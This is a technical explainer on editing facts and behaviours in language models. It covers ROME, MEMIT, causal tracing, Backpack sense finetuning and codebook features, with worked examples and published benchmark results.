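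The last step writes the pair into W. The new matrix Ŵ must satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly, while adding as little squared error as possible to the old pairs. Write K for the matrix whose columns are the old keys, and let C = KKᵀ. Setting the derivative of the constrained error to zero gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ for some vector Λ, and the condition on k* determines Λ. The result is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

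The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Nobody knows which keys pretraining stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. An average works as well as a sum because scaling C by a constant doesn't change the update. A full edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

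### Why the update needs C

To see what C does, suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix and the layer has stored the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, so C = diag(4, 1). The editor wants the key (1, 1) to produce (1, 3). It now produces (1, 1), so the second output has to rise by 2.

Here C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 1.25, so Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6). The update therefore does not change the first row of W and adds 1.6 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6) to the second. The table compares this update with the one obtained by setting C to the identity matrix, which ignores how often each key occurs.

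| | With C = diag(4, 1) | With C = identity |
|---|---|---|
| Row added to W | (0.4, 1.6) | (1, 1) |
| Change at the edited key (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Change at the common key (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Change at the rare key (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Squared change over the five stored keys | 3.2 | 5 |

Any added row (a, b) with a + b = 2 would make the edit work, so the choice among them affects only the other keys, and a change at the common key counts four times. More generally, C is large in directions that many keys share, so multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the update in those directions. ROME's update therefore depends mostly on whatever is unusual about the subject's key. Rare keys are less protected, as the change of 1.6 shows, so the edit disturbs an obscure subject whose key resembles that of the Space Needle more than it disturbs a common word.

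Within the edited layer, this side effect is as predictable as scaling a sense in a Backpack. A token with key k receives a fixed fraction of the full correction:

((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

For the common key, the fraction is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Unlike a change to a Backpack's sense, ROME's change then passes through the attention and MLPs of later layers, so we can't tell from the fraction how much any probability will change. ROME's update also has a wider effect than an edit to one word's sense, because it can affect any token for which this fraction isn't zero.

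### Writing many facts at once

MEMIT drops the requirement that each new pair fit exactly. It instead minimizes the total squared error over the old and new pairs together. Put the new keys in the columns of a matrix K₁, and let the columns of R hold the gap between each wanted value and the current output. The best change to W is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by λ, which sets how much the old pairs count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, where ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly and MEMIT only keeps the error in storing it small.

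In the example above, with C₀ = diag(4, 1), this formula adds only (0.22, 0.89) to the second row. The second output for the edited key rises from 1 to 2.11, short of the target of 3, and the second output for the common key changes by 0.22 instead of 0.4. Doubling C₀ would leave the edited output at 1.77. Meng and colleagues found the same trade-off in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. As they raised λ in the MEMIT experiments, locality improved while efficacy and generalization fell, and they settled on λ = 15,000.

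MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because smaller weight changes tend to be safer. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, counting from zero. For each fact, it first finds the hidden vector that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. The target change at each layer is the remaining gap to that vector divided by the number of layers left, including the current one. If the gap is 6 units, the target for layer 3 is 1 unit. If that edit closes only 0.6 units, the target for layer 4 is 5.4 / 5 = 1.08. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap after every layer, since changing one layer alters the input to the next.

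### The original results

Both papers used two sets of test questions. One is zsRE, a question-answering dataset of real facts, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. An edit succeeds if the right answer becomes the model's top prediction. The locality question is a random question on an unrelated topic, such as when the Wave Hill walk-off ended.

Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder than zsRE. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Two paraphrases, often with unrelated text in front, test generalization. Ten neighbourhood prompts test locality by asking about similar subjects that share the original answer, such as other organizations based in Ankara. zsRE lacks hard negatives like these. In the Gazi University example, the edit succeeds if "Glasgow" becomes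 more likely than "Ankara", and a neighbourhood prompt counts as unharmed if "Ankara" is still more likely.

The table gives the original scores in per cent. In the single-edit tests, each edited model contained one new fact.

| Test and model | Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | ROME, single (7,500 records) | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
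| CounterFact, GPT-J | none | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| | ROME, single (2,000 records) | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, 10,000 in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| CounterFact, GPT-NeoX (20B) | none | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| | MEMIT, 10,000 together | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL | none | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
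| | ROME, single (10,000 records) | 99.8 | under 90.0 | 24.2 |
| zsRE, GPT-J | none | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| | ROME, 10,000 in sequence | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| | MEMIT, 10,000 together | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 |

ROME stood out in 2022 because it scored well on all three measures, efficacy, paraphrases and locality. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, finetuning one layer scored 100% on efficacy and 87.9% on paraphrases, but only 40.4% on locality. Limiting the size of the weight changes raised locality to 70.3% but cut the paraphrase score to 48.7%. MEND scored 65.4% on paraphrases and 37.9% on locality. ROME stood out less on zsRE, where two editors trained on zsRE data scored higher on paraphrases.

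After 10,000 sequential edits, ROME scored almost exactly 50% on every CounterFact measure, the same as choosing randomly between the two answers. Its locality score of 0.9% on zsRE shows that the model was badly damaged. In GPT-J, ROME performed well up to about ten edits but was declining by 32. For small numbers of edits, it generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly worse locality, probably because it enforces each edit as an exact constraint.

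Locality scores on zsRE are a poor measure of the damage from an edit, because the test uses random questions, which are unlikely to involve a key close to the edited one. Finetuning one layer of GPT-2 XL lowered locality by only one percentage point on zsRE, from 24.2% to 23.2%, but almost halved it on CounterFact.

CounterFact has weaknesses too. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even when some other word is more likely than both. The difference between the two probabilities is more informative. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, it averaged 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and only 62.7 points on paraphrases, while the success rates were 100.0% and 96.4%. Most answers are also very short. Park and Jo found that 98% of 20,877 CounterFact targets are a single token for the Llama 3 tokenizer.

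The MEMIT paper also includes two practical trials on GPT-J. Edits that added the results of the November 2022 US elections succeeded on all the edited prompts and on 94% of paraphrases. Edits that assigned 289 stars to their constellations raised the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%. But neither method handles reversed statements. An edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" doesn't change the answer to "The CEO of Apple is", which needs a separate edit.

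### Does tracing find the best layer?

The ROME paper presented its edits as support for causal tracing. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Generalization peaked at layer 18, close to where the traced effect of the MLPs had peaked, at about layer 17. Finetuning attention weights in a late layer could make the model repeat a new fact on the original prompt, but not on paraphrases. The MEMIT paper also found that edits to late MLPs and to attention did considerably worse.

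These comparisons average over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing also works for individual facts. If one fact has its strongest trace at layer 5 and another at layer 17, an editor who trusts tracing should edit them at those layers. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

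At ROME's usual layer, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression predicting the success of each edit, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the fact's trace raised this to 94.8%.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, but much of that variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, since average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. That would leave tracing little to explain. On paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, which left more for tracing to explain, but adding the trace raised the figure only to 30.3%. Tracing did no better for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, where it added 0.2 points.

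Hase and colleagues also tried to design an editing task on which tracing would succeed. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer from a noisy subject, the same input causal tracing uses. Only the last task showed a clear positive relationship, and even there tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a hidden vector gathers information over many layers, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The ROME paper had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, a trace may correctly identify where pretraining stored a fact, even though the fact could also be edited elsewhere. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last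 token and to the early and middle MLPs, but their result is evidence against using it to choose which layer to edit for each fact.

### One layer for each model

More recent work suggests that editing methods rarely need a separate layer for each fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited every test fact at every layer with a revised version of ROME. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average. This comparison favours the per-fact layers, because each is chosen after its results are known. Even so, on CounterFact the single layer reached an efficacy of 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in Llama 2 7B and 100% in Gemma 3 12B, against 100% for the best layer per fact in all three. The gap was widest on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where GPT-2 XL reached 82.6% with the single layer and 89.0% with the best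 layer per fact. Good layers differed much more between models than between datasets.

Causal tracing is a reasonable way to choose that one layer, since traced layers beat random ones, but it is not the best. For each layer, Datta and colleagues computed the gradients of the loss on the old answer and on the new answer, and chose the layer where the dot product of the two was largest. In GPT-2 XL, this gradient method gave an efficacy of 95.9% on CounterFact and 74.8% on WikiBio, compared with 94.2% and 68.9% for tracing. It was also at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, whereas tracing sometimes took about as long as trying them all.

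In Llama 2 7B, editing randomly chosen layers gave an average efficacy of 95.8% on zsRE, compared with 96.3% for the gradient-chosen layer. The gap was wider on rephrased questions, at 81.2% against 89.9%. This fits the idea that an edit in almost any layer can force an answer to one prompt, but its location has more influence on whether the answer carries over to other prompts.

A trace can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find" and layer 20 with a third phrasing. The results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, so tracing may be good enough to choose a band of layers but not a single layer.

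Many researchers now use tracing to help choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) selects a band of neighbouring layers for MEMIT from traces of 100 prompts per model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses tracing to select layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and also compares eight candidate bands by editing the same 1,000 CounterFact records in each. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by measuring the edits directly.

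The choice of layers may matter less for other kinds of editor. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested an editor that uses trained networks to change Gemma 3. Its efficacy was 94.8% when editing the last three layers, 95.2% for traced layers and 96.0% for layers chosen separately for each input.

### What a successful edit proves

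The dispute also concerns the opposite inference, from a successful edit to where a model stores something. The ROME paper took successful edits as evidence that middle MLPs store facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of inference on truthfulness. They used probes on the attention heads of Alpaca-7B, the parallel units that make up its attention layers, to find the 16 heads out of 1,024 whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers.

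Adding a simple steering vector to those 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch replaced the simple vector with an edit optimized for whichever heads were being edited, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the larger edits, and none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy. The experiment shows that a powerful editing method can succeed in places with no special connection to the behaviour, though it tested truthfulness and attention, so it doesn't show that facts are spread evenly over a model's MLPs. ROME also optimizes its value vector, so its success at layer 18 is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it first appears.

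Some researchers reply that the problem comes from particular methods of locating facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons to edit instead of whole layers. It reports better locality than editors based on causal tracing, which often disturbed similar but unrelated facts, but it also reports some loss of fluency.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) responds to Hase and colleagues by arguing that tracing a model's output tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer in the required format. Editing those components can leave the fact in place, so a differently formatted question may still draw it out, and further training may restore the old answer. Finetuning the components that look the fact up produced more robust edits. This result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, because they mainly measured whether an edit produced the new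 answer. That may be enough for correcting an outdated fact, but removing dangerous knowledge also requires making the old answer unrecoverable, and finding the right components may matter a great deal for that.

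## Fixing a behaviour from a single example

Editing a fact in a dense transformer requires first choosing a layer. In a Backpack, the place to edit is more obvious, because everything the word "MacBook" adds directly to the output scores comes from that word's sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues edited facts by changing these vectors by hand in 2023. A year later, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* automated the idea and compared it with ordinary finetuning.

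This is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of the two kinds of model. Under the tightest limit on side effects, the automated method raised the Backpack's success rate by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for finetuning the whole Backpack. But the paper doesn't compare the method with the strongest dense editor under equal conditions, so the result is weaker evidence about architecture than it first seems.

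### Swapping Apple for HP

The manual edit made a Backpack associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple. Write c for one sense vector of "MacBook", and e_Apple and e_HP for the embeddings of the two company names. The dot product s = c · e_Apple is the score that the sense gives "Apple". The edit removes the part of c that points along e_Apple and adds a matching amount of e_HP:

c′ = c − (s / ‖e_Apple‖²) e_Apple + (s / ‖e_HP‖²) e_HP

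This follows the description in the 2023 paper. The formula printed there divides by the squared length of one of Apple's sense vectors rather than of Apple's embedding, which would not give an exact projection.

If the two embeddings are at right angles, the sense's score for "Apple" drops to zero and its score for "HP" rises by s. A sense that never favoured "Apple" has an s near zero and hardly changes. But two computer makers probably have similar embeddings, so the swap would be incomplete. If the embeddings had equal length and a cosine of 0.3, a sense that gave "Apple" a score of 2 would still give it 0.6 after the swap, and its score for "HP" would rise by 1.4.

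The evidence for this edit is a few samples of text. Given the opening "The MacBook is best known for its form factor", the edited model continued with "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". A similar edit made the model associate the American football player Tom Brady with the Colts instead of the Patriots. Hewitt and colleagues call this a qualitative proof of concept. They did not count how often the edit worked or test what else it changed, and they had to choose by hand which words to swap.

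### Learning from one simple example

The 2024 study replaced the samples with a benchmark. Each behaviour has one canonical example, a short and simple statement of what the model should or shouldn't do. The tests use the same countries, companies or professions in more complex or natural text. For capitals, the training sentence averages about 10 tokens, while the test is a paragraph of about 110 tokens that mentions the country, leads up to its capital and stops just before naming it.

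A model passes a test if the relevant probability crosses a fixed threshold. Hewitt and colleagues chose thresholds because natural text rarely has one correct next word. After "The capital of Mauritius is", for instance, "the" and "near" are also reasonable, so the threshold for the capital's name is only 20%.

| Task | Canonical example | Condition for success | Examples / tests |
|---|---|---|---|
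| Capitals | The capital of Nauru is Yaren | at least 20% on the capital | 119 / 583 |
| Chief executives | The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo | at least 5% on the name | 86 / 403 |
| Stereotypes | An aspect of researchers is coldhearted (to unlearn) | under 0.1% on the stereotype | 1,053 / 1,053 |
| Pronouns | The nurse said she / he | probabilities within a factor of 1.5 | 20 / 360 |
| Recent topics | a paragraph about the singer Phoebe Bridgers | at least 5% on a related name | 76 / 486 |
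| Rare verbs | The pilots screen (not "screens") incoming flight data | right form 16 times as likely | 240 / 360 |

The stereotypes come from StereoSet. GPT-4 wrote the paragraphs about capitals and chief executives, while the tests on recent topics come from Wikipedia.

The edited model must also stay close to the original on general text. Its average loss there may be at most 1.001, 1.0001 or 1.00001 times the original's, depending on the experiment. The Backpack has a perplexity of 20.1 on web text, which is a loss of about 3. The loosest cap lets that perplexity rise to 20.16 and the strictest to 20.1006. The cap covers all of a task's examples together, so a model that learns 119 capitals must still be under it after learning them all.

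Hewitt and colleagues tuned each method on one set of examples and tests, then trained it again on a separate set of the same size and reported the second round's results, averaged over ten runs. This prevents a method from scoring well only because its settings happen to suit particular countries. It also makes the task harder, since a learning rate that barely keeps the model within the cap on one set may push it over on the next. They therefore ended training at the last pass through the examples that kept the model within the cap.

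### Choosing and training a few senses

Sense finetuning starts by finding the sense vectors that matter for an example. Each sense c gets the score

weight on c when the model predicts the target − λ × average total weight on c in general text

where λ is usually 1,000. In the Nauru example, suppose a sense of "of" has a weight of 0.3 when the model predicts "Yaren" and an average of 0.05 in general text. Its score is 0.3 − 50, far below zero. A sense of "aur", one of the tokens that make up "Nauru", might have a weight of 0.2 for the target and only 0.00002 in general text, for a score of 0.18. The second term thus steers training away from common words, where a change would affect a great deal of text.

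For each example, the method selects 5 to 12 of the model's about 804,000 senses and trains them together. The rest of the network stays frozen, including the transformer that computes the contextualization weights. Each selected sense gets its own correction outside the shared feed-forward network, so the senses of other tokens don't change.

Because the logits are linear in the senses, the training step is simple. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on general text close to the original ones, one step with learning rate η changes a selected sense by

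η × α × (e_target − Σ_w p(w) e_w)

Here α is the weight on the sense, e_target is the embedding of the correct next token, and the sum is the average embedding of the tokens the model currently predicts. The update moves the sense towards the correct token's embedding and away from that average. Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, uses much the same update. When the model already predicts the target with near certainty, the two terms cancel and the sense stops moving.

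"Yaren" consists of two tokens, "Y" and "aren", and training changes the selected senses of "aur" so that they raise the logits of both. Suppose training raises one sense's dot product with "Y" by 4. If that sense has a weight of 0.5 in the canonical sentence, the logit of "Y" rises by 2, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 7.4. In a long paragraph where the weight is 0.2, the logit rises by 0.8, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The edit carries over to the paragraph because the sense raises the logits of the same tokens wherever it appears.

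The same property can cause overgeneralization. The sense vector does not encode that Yaren is the capital rather than an airport or a person. If the unchanged transformer gives the sense a weight of 0.2 in a sentence about some other place in Nauru, "Y" gets the same boost there. Hewitt and colleagues accordingly describe changing associations between words as the most obvious use of the method.

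### Results on the Backpack

The experiment used the 170-million-parameter Backpack from 2023. The two baselines were full finetuning, which updates every parameter, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a trainable low-rank update to chosen weight matrices. The table gives the success rate before editing and each method's gain in percentage points under the loosest and strictest caps.

| Task | Before | Full, 1.001 | LoRA, 1.001 | Senses, 1.001 | Full, 1.00001 | LoRA, 1.00001 | Senses, 1.00001 |
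|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Chief executives | 3.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Pronouns | 9.2 | 5.2 | −0.9 | 13.9 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Recent topics | 23.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rare verbs | 56.4 | 16.7 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Average | 29.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

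At the middle cap, sense finetuning gained an average of 6.0 points, full finetuning 0.8 and LoRA 0.6. As the cap tightened from 1.001 to 1.00001, sense finetuning kept more than half of its gain, while the other methods lost nearly all of theirs.

Pronouns and rare verbs account for almost four-fifths of the gain at the strictest cap. The advantage on facts is much smaller. For capitals, the 2.6 points for senses and 2.0 for full finetuning are too close to tell apart, given a standard error of about 0.4 on the second figure. At the loosest cap, full finetuning did as well as senses on chief executives and rare verbs.

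The edited model still failed most of the tests on facts and pronouns. Even at the strictest cap, where sense finetuning had its clearest advantage, success rose only from 9.2% to 21.2% on pronouns and from 9.9% to 12.5% on capitals. No method made much progress on recent topics, perhaps because the training paragraph often doesn't contain the name being tested.

The cap favours sense finetuning. Changing a sense of "aur" has no effect on a text without that token, whereas updating all the weights can change the loss on every text. A tight cap therefore favours edits tied to rare words, because damage to the few texts that contain those words has little effect on the average loss.

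### Where the edits go too far

Each task has its own hard negatives. For capitals, the model must name another city in the same country, such as Kyoto for Japan. The pronoun tests resemble the earlier sentence about the nurse's pen. For stereotypes, the model must give a dictionary definition of the group. For chief executives, it must name the heads of companies that weren't in the training examples.

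Hewitt and colleagues measured how much the loss on the correct completion rose. Sense finetuning raised it by an average of 2.2 at the loosest cap, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.0 at the strictest. Full finetuning never raised the average loss, and LoRA raised it by at most 0.3. Sense finetuning overgeneralized, except under the strictest cap.

Most of the harm came from two tasks. At the loosest cap, the loss on definitions of the stereotyped groups rose from 51.9 to 59.1. Each figure is the total loss over a whole definition, so a typical definition became about 1,300 times less likely (exp 7.2). The loss on ordinary sentences with the nouns and verbs from the rare-verb examples rose by 5.4. Accepting that cap would raise the average success rate but make the model less accurate about what the edited words mean.

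The pronoun edit did no measurable harm even at the loosest cap, where it gained 13.9 points. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the edited model can still copy a pronoun that appears earlier in the text. This is the best evidence so far that a sense edit can leave hard negatives like the pen sentence intact. In the dense Pythia models, both LoRA and full finetuning noticeably reduced the ability to repeat the right pronoun.

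### What MEMIT needs to know

Hewitt and colleagues compared full finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT at the middle cap on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. LoRA did best on average and full finetuning worst. None of the three made much difference to stereotypes or recent topics. MEMIT did the least harm on hard negatives but generalized poorly.

MEMIT performed poorly in the main experiment largely because Hewitt and colleagues did not mark the subject within each prompt. They treated the whole prompt as the subject, which would attach a pronoun edit to "said", the last token of "The nurse said". In a second experiment, they marked the subject itself, which is "nurse" in this example. The table shows the gains in percentage points on Pythia 6.9B.

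| Task | Plain text | Subject marked |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Chief executives | 1.7 | 21.8 |
| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Pronouns | 7.3 | 32.2 |
| Rare verbs | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Recent topics | −0.1 | not tested |

A test sentence such as "I went over to talk to the nurse;" contains "nurse" but not "The nurse said", which probably explains most of the improvement on pronouns. MEMIT made the bias worse in tests by Qin and colleagues, but Hewitt and colleagues kept its way of writing to the weights, gave it an objective that balances "he" and "she", and found that it worked well.

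These are the paper's largest gains on facts and pronouns at that cap, and they come from a dense transformer. Over the five tasks common to both experiments, MEMIT gained an average of 15.1 points with the subject marked and 2.6 points with it unmarked. Sense finetuning on the Backpack gained an average of 7.1 points on the same tasks at the same cap. Pythia 6.9B is about 40 times the size of the Backpack and was trained on different data, so these averages don't show which method is better.

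Whether marking the subject counts as unfair help depends on the use. Someone who writes "The capital of Nauru is Yaren" could easily mark Nauru as the subject. The subject is less clear in examples about rare verbs or stereotypes, and MEMIT gained almost nothing on those even when a subject was marked. Sense finetuning finds the relevant tokens by itself, which is useful when many kinds of example arrive as plain text.

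*Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (Hewitt, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, described LoRA's success against purpose-built editors as perhaps surprising, and as a challenge to the idea that understanding models has made them easier to fix. The challenge is weaker than it looks for facts and pronouns, because MEMIT lacked the subject it was designed to use in that comparison.

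### Lending the edits to GPT-J

A small Backpack knows much less than a large dense model, so Hewitt and colleagues tried to transfer its edits to GPT-J, which uses the same tokens. They left GPT-J's weights alone and changed its output by what the Backpack had learned:

log p_edited = log p_GPT-J + β (log p_tuned Backpack − log p_original Backpack) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, the formula multiplies each of GPT-J's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned Backpack's probability to the original Backpack's. Suppose sense finetuning raises a capital's probability in the Backpack from 1% to 3%, and GPT-J gives it 10%. Tripling that and rescaling all the probabilities gives about 25%, which passes the 20% threshold. Where tuning hasn't changed the Backpack's predictions, the ratio is 1 and GPT-J's prediction stays the same. Hewitt and colleagues set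 β as close to 1 as the loss cap allowed.

Running two Backpacks takes little more computation than running one. The tuned and original versions have the same contextualization weights, so the program computes those once and repeats only the final sum.

The table shows the average gain over all six tasks, from a starting success rate of 40.2%.

| Loss cap | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J with Backpack |
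|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 1.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 1.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The combination was best only at the strictest cap. Almost half of its total gain there came from rare verbs (11.9 points, compared with 2.0 for LoRA). On capitals it gained 4.2 points and LoRA gained 3.5, a difference well within the uncertainty. When the cap was looser, LoRA was far better at teaching GPT-J the names of chief executives, gaining 16.6 points at the middle cap compared with 1.0 for the combination. On hard negatives, the combination showed the same pattern as the Backpack alone, with loss rising by an average of 2.29 at the loosest cap and not at all at the strictest.

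The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Teaching language models with canonical examples*, says that the combination outperforms finetuning GPT-J. The 2024 abstract limits the claim to one setting, which fits the results better.

The combination also changes GPT-J's output without changing GPT-J itself, so the correction lasts only while the Backpack runs alongside it.

### Is the architecture responsible?

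Hewitt and colleagues treat the GPT-J result as evidence that a Backpack with sense finetuning is more adaptable than a model 35 times its size. They suggest that a weaker model's architecture may make it a better target for editing. Several features of the experiments make this hard to establish.

The most obvious gap is in the Backpack results. The section on them begins by listing full finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT as comparisons, but its table has no column for MEMIT. Hewitt's thesis reprints the table six months later. Both baselines in the table are ways of finetuning the same Backpack, so it compares training methods within one architecture.

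LoRA may also have been a poor fit for the Backpack. Hewitt and colleagues say they always applied it to the transformer's MLP matrices. In a Backpack, the transformer only computes contextualization weights, so changing it can make the model rely more on a sense that already favours "Yaren", but can't make a sense favour "Yaren" that doesn't already. This would explain why LoRA beat full finetuning on Pythia but lost to it on the Backpack. MEMIT would have the same limitation if applied to those layers.

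The GPT-J comparison sets a Backpack against a dense transformer, but not on equal terms. As with Pythia, Hewitt and colleagues tried 25 random settings for sense finetuning and only 10 for each method on the dense model. They also used 32-bit numbers for the Backpack and the coarser 16-bit format bfloat16 for GPT-J. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If GPT-J's weights stayed in that format during training, rounding would have erased single updates smaller than about 0.00006, and most of the learning rates in the search for full finetuning would produce smaller updates than that. This could have hurt most at the strictest cap, which requires small changes. They had to run MEMIT in a different 16-bit format because it did badly in bfloat16.

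The comparison lacks a baseline that would help separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of choosing what to train. An experimenter could finetune only the input embeddings of a few rare tokens, such as "aur", in a dense transformer. Like a sense edit, this would leave all text without those tokens unchanged and so do well under a tight cap. If it also generalized to natural paragraphs, much of the Backpack's advantage would come from editing rare words. Otherwise, more of it would come from the linear path from senses to output.

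The finding about training methods still holds despite these objections. On this Backpack, training a few selected senses teaches pronouns, rare verbs and the avoidance of stereotypes far better than finetuning under a tight cap, by margins many times the standard errors. The GPT-J result shows that edits made in a small Backpack can improve a much larger dense model. Neither result shows that Backpacks are easier to edit than dense transformers in general, or that sense finetuning is better than locate-and-edit methods at changing facts.

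Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. In November 2026, Skianis and colleagues reviewed later work on Backpacks, covering Chinese text, adaptation to other languages and search, and mentioned no rerun of these tests. They re-evaluated the released 2023 model and reproduced its published results on word similarity, but their own editing experiment covers only gender bias. Hewitt suggests in his thesis that interest is limited partly because the fixes a Backpack allows are "simply too low-level" for the wider research community.

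### Adding senses to a finished model

A newer approach could make a fairer test possible. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, asked whether an existing dense transformer could acquire sense vectors after training. Converting SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, into a Backpack ruined it. Its perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the method. They then kept the original model frozen and added a sense pathway beside it:

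final hidden vector = original hidden vector + g × weighted sum of senses

The number g starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Training increases the pathway's effect only as far as it helps. Perplexity stayed at 25.09. The logits are still linear in the senses, as in a Backpack.

To test control over the model's predictions, Cruz and Aji strengthened one sense of a word by 20% and checked whether substitutes that people had suggested for the word became more likely. They did in 89.8% of 5,161 cases when the sense was chosen using the model's own top predictions, and in about half when it was chosen at random. The average rise in the substitutes' probability was tiny, about 0.1%.

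Cruz and Aji also edited the best single coordinate of the dense hidden vector in each case and compared this with editing the best sense. On average, the dense edit moved the substitutes' probability 6.2 times as far, with 31 times the KL divergence. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the effect, so an edit with 6.2 times the effect should have almost 40 times the KL. A dense edit scaled down to the same effect as the sense edit would therefore have had a slightly lower KL, so these averages don't support Cruz and Aji's conclusion that senses steer more precisely.

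Cruz and Aji did not try canonical examples, but their model would be well suited to comparing editing methods on them. LoRA, MEMIT and sense finetuning could all start from the same network, with the same knowledge and biases. This would remove the differences in size and training data that complicate every comparison between the Backpack and Pythia or GPT-J.

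## Steering the topic of generated text

Steering the topic means getting a model to write about a chosen subject, such as football, when nothing in the prompt mentions it. Steering has to influence a whole passage, whereas an edit to a fact aims for a single right word. Steering is only useful if the passage still makes sense.

Codebook models have the most striking topic-steering results of any editable architecture. Switching on the right codes raised the share of texts that mention football from 7.5% to 95%. However, an early steering vector for a dense transformer did about as well on a similar test with weddings. Neither test measured the quality of the generated text. Dense steering has done much worse on stricter tests, which nobody seems to have tried on a codebook model.

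### Replacing activations with codes

To build a codebook model, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, start with a pretrained transformer and insert a codebook after each attention head, each MLP, or both. Each codebook usually holds 10,000 codes. The model compares the activation a at that point with every code c_i by cosine similarity:

sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (‖a‖ ‖c_i‖)

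It then discards the activation a and passes on the sum of the k most similar codes. Suppose k = 2, a is (3.2, 0.9) and the codes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Their cosine similarities to a are 0.96, 0.87 and 0.27, so the output is (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). An activation of (6.4, 1.8) would give the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length.

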